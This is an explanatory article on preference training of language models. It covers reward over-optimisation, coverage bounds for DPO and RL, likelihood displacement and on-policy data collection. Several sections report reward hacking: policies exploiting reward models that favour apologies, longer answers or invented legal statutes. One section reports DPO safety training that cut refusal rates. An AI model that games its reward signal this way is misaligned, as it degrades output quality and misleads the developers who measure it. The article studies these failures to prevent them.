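*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the starting model produces the overrated response 2% of the time. The reward correlates positively with true quality across the starting model's outputs, so the reward model looks informative until optimisation begins. In a real case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

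In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, by using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the training reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the starting model, while the gold reward peaked and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same effect in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only select among a model's samples. Over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

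### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage by how much more common a response could become. They assume that the dataset's responses come from the starting model π₀, and look for a number C such that, for every prompt and response,

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C

Global coverage requires this to hold for every policy π that training could produce, while local coverage requires it only for policies whose average KL divergence from the starting model is below some limit. The policy with the invented statutes has a KL divergence of 2.8 and makes them 506 times as common, so if the limit is above 2.8, C must be at least 506.

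Global coverage is hard to achieve with text. If there are 10^100 possible answers to a prompt, at least one has a starting probability of 10^−100 or less. A policy that always gave that answer would require C to be at least 10^100. Local coverage can exclude this policy because its KL divergence would be at least 230.

Local coverage can still be poor, because a modest average divergence allows a huge change in the probability of one response. For instance, a policy with a KL divergence of 2.8 could raise the probability of a single response from about 3 in 100 trillion to 10%. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume both that C is reasonably small and that the divergence is limited.

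Coverage matters because it limits how much an error can grow. Let ε be the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy's loss, compared with the best policy under the penalised objective, is at most a constant times

C · √ε

The proof compares a response from the best policy with one from the trained policy. Each response can be up to C times as common under its policy as in the data, so a pair can be up to C² times as common. Taking the square root of the average squared error turns C² into C. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual loss can be much smaller. For the invented statutes, the formula allows a loss of about 61, but the actual loss is 1.3.

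A dataset can have good connectivity but poor coverage, because its comparisons can link current responses well and still include few of the responses the trained policy will write.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for this guarantee, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a penalty measured on fresh samples. DPO needs broader coverage because it computes its loss only on responses in the dataset.

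Suppose the starting model writes answers A and B half the time each and almost never writes D. Both A and B have a true reward of 0, so the best policy leaves them at 50% each. In DPO, the policy's implied reward for an answer is τ · ln(π/π₀). With τ at 0.1, a policy that gives A and B 45.2% each implies a reward of −0.01 for both, which is close to the true value, and the gap between them is exactly right. But this policy answers D 9.5% of the time, and DPO's loss doesn't change because D appears in no record.

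In Song and colleagues' proof, the starting model gives D zero probability, so the KL divergence becomes infinite. A real language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so the divergence would be large but finite.

Reinforcement learning generates D and measures the penalty on it. If D had a starting probability of one in a trillion, the reward model would have to score it about 2.5 higher than A and B to make raising that probability to 9.5% worthwhile.

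This protection works only if the reward model can't give D an extreme score. The theorem assumes that all learned scores lie between −R′ and R′, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them. The policy's KL divergence is then at most 2R′/τ, because the starting model incurs no penalty and moving away from it can raise the average score by at most 2R′. With R′ at 1 and τ at 0.1, the limit is 20, which still allows optimisation to make a response up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as common. Bounding the reward model's scores therefore doesn't prevent the 500-fold increase in invented statutes.

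The theorem also assumes that true rewards are bounded, that judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the reward model is accurate on average on the starting model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning, but not that it is necessary.

To test the role of the penalty, they added one to DPO, measured on fresh samples, and called the result HyPO, which needs no new labels. In 2024, they compared HyPO with DPO by training small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

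| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL divergence | HyPO KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with HyPO (30.7%) than with DPO (28.4%). But HyPO did worse than PPO at summarisation, so the penalty can explain only part of reinforcement learning's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better. A mathematical survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), likewise advises against using DPO when the dataset covers the possible responses poorly.

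Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question whether DPO would ever output the policy in Song and colleagues' proof. They also show that even global coverage may not be enough. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. The policy starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one-third, so C is only 3.

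The result depends on which pairs the developer compares. With τ at 1, if nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns θ = 1. The probability of the best response falls to 9%, and the average true reward drops from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all are between the first two, DPO learns θ = −0.5, and the average rises to 2.20. Reinforcement learning with accurate rewards would not lower the average in either case.

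This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that DPO's implied rewards are accurate on the data, because a policy with one adjustable number can't meet that condition. Large language models are far more flexible, but they can't represent every set of rewards either. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable term for each response in the dataset, so that the policy doesn't have to fit rewards it can't represent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback scored 39.3% with AuxDPO and 27.1% with ordinary DPO on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

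### When both responses become less likely

DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely while widening the ratio between them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and explains where the lost probability goes.

A language model represents each word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a vector. Training it to prefer one word over another moves its internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Each word's score then rises or falls depending on how well its vector matches that direction. If the chosen and rejected words are similar, much of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may match an unrelated or opposite word better than the chosen one.

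To simplify, suppose one number represents how strongly a word expresses agreement. "Yes" is 1, "No" is −1 and "Never" is −1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its state by a positive amount, because −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. If the state moves by 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| Word | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 23.5% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 1% |
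| Yes (not in the pair) | 5% | 75.5% |

The loss has fallen because "No" went from 8.5 to 23 times as likely as "Never", but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models trained on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Displacement can also be harmless, as when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely.

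For longer responses, they measure similarity with the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal states as it processes the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

Razin and colleagues ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. Training made the chosen responses more likely in the lowest-scoring groups, but as the scores rose, it made them increasingly less likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect. Long rejected responses tend to raise the CHES score, so a developer who uses it to filter pairs should adjust for length.

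Pairs of similar responses are especially dangerous in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as preferable to non-refusals. On more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs with DPO cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the only aim was to make it refuse. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the rate.

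Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a term that rewarded imitating the chosen responses did. Pairs with one clear refusal and one clearly harmful answer had lower scores, so developers should collect such pairs.

Falling probabilities can be harmless. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds them on test data as well as training data, and links them to UltraFeedback's use of responses from other models. If the best response isn't in the dataset, a good policy has to take probability away from the responses that are. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with comparisons covering only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the chosen responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. When the responses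 shared no features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but without any information about which were good.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A policy may learn very slowly from a reward model even if the model ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, meaning that scores differ little across the responses the policy is likely to write. If all those responses score between 0.500 and 0.501, the policy gains almost no reward by moving from one to another, even if the ranking is perfect.

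The minimum training time needed for a given improvement provably scales as the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this minimum by ten. An inaccurate reward model can improve a policy faster than an accurate one, at least for a while, if it scores one good response much higher than the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because different policies produce different responses.

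To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts. They varied the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, rather than from UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM labelled the pairs, and its scores were treated as the true reward.

| Pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
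|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

A developer who tested these reward models only on UltraFeedback would pick the one that was least accurate on the policy's responses. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Training on a mixture with 75% of its pairs from the policy kept nearly all of the gain on the policy's responses and most of the accuracy elsewhere.

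They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Across all the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated with variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on UltraFeedback at −0.51. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, policies trained on the learned rewards stopped improving sooner than those trained on the true reward, and their true reward sometimes fell.

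### What benchmark scores predict

Reward benchmarks predict how well a reward model selects responses much better than they predict how well it trains a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from several tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

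Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with PPO. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results to some extent. But among reward models that shared the policy's base model and training prompts, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they came from a different base model or had learned from different prompts. They advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts.

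Coverage helps explain the difference. Choosing the best of 16 responses can make any response at most 16 times as common, so C is at most 16, while PPO has no such fixed limit. With best-of-16 selection, even a reward model that always favoured answers citing an invented statute would raise their share only from 0.1% to 1.6%.

More recent results also show that reward models with similar benchmark scores can lead to very different training results. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily when each was used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

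NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy on Arena-Hard, and that the reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, whereas lengths stayed much more stable and chat results were better with 72 billion.

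A more direct check is to save the policy at several points during training, sample pairs of its responses and have judges compare them without seeing the reward model's scores. With 300 pairs at each point, the developer can estimate the reward model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious decline. Judges should also compare each saved policy with the starting model. If the training reward is still rising but judges no longer prefer the newer policy, the developer should stop training or collect more comparisons.

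### Collecting comparisons on the current policy's responses

New comparisons can correct an error once the policy has made it common. When half of the policy's answers cite invented statutes, about 500 of every 1,000 new pairs contrast such an answer with an ordinary one, compared with about two of every 1,000 in the original dataset. Judges who recognise the invented statutes would then give the reward model plenty of evidence against citing them.

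The same process helps with good responses that start out rare. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a version of DPO that samples pairs from the current policy, gets labels for them, updates the policy and repeats. They prove that if each round has enough labels, the policy moves close enough to the best policy to cover the best policy's responses better. The next round's comparisons are then more informative, which brings the policy closer still.

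Their measure of coverage, again written C, compares how much the features of responses vary under the best policy and under the one that supplies the samples. If R limits how far the policy's weights can be from the best ones and e is the error the developer will accept, the number of labels needed grows roughly as follows, leaving out constants and some smaller factors:

- **One fixed dataset:** C / e²
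- **Repeated collection:** the larger of R² / e² and C · ln(R/e)

With C at 10,000, R at 5 and e at 0.1, these come to 1,000,000 and about 39,000. The omitted constants can be large, so these are not estimates for a real project. The second figure is smaller because the factor for poor coverage is multiplied by only a small number instead of by 1/e², which is 100 here.

The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that a labeller's choices match the true preferences exactly. The policy must be a simple one whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of known features, and it must be able to represent the best policy. Each round must have at least about C labels. Repeated collection therefore doesn't remove the initial difficulty, because a policy that almost never writes good answers may not produce any for the judges to choose. Under a further assumption about how coverage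 improves, Kim and colleagues find that most labels should go to the early rounds, when coverage is poor, and to a final round for precision.

They also propose mixing the policy's samples with others chosen in advance to vary as many features as possible. In theory, this needs only two rounds and no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. But the developer would have to know the relevant features and solve a separate optimisation problem for each prompt, which would be difficult for free text.

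Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the labeller. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds of data collection, compared with 41.3% after three passes through a fixed dataset. On a summarisation task, DPO on the first round's data levelled off after one pass, while repeated collection kept improving the policy. Part of the advantage may come from extra labels, since each round added new ones. Reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiments did not include the cost and delay of asking people.

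A developer who repeats the process should keep measuring the penalty from the starting model. Some methods measure it from the previous round's policy, which lets the changes accumulate. With the same reward model, three such rounds with τ at 0.1 have the same effect as one with τ at 0.033, and with enough rounds the policy gives only its highest-scoring response. REBEL, which works this way, reached 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in its third round and fell to 42.9% by its fifth.

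New samples from one policy tend to resemble one another. Safety training on Llama's own responses halved its refusals, so new samples do not prevent that failure. If both responses in a pair are refusals, the developer should sample again or take one response from another model.

More rounds can't correct a labeller who is consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues note that the policy then converges to the labeller's preferences, whatever the true preferences are. Suppose labellers can't tell that a statute is invented, and 60% prefer the answer that cites it because it sounds authoritative. With τ at 0.1, the best policy for these labellers cites invented statutes in about 5.5% of its answers, up from 0.1% in the starting model. Further rounds would bring the policy closer to 5.5%, so the developer would need to give the labellers a way to check the statutes before paying for more labels.
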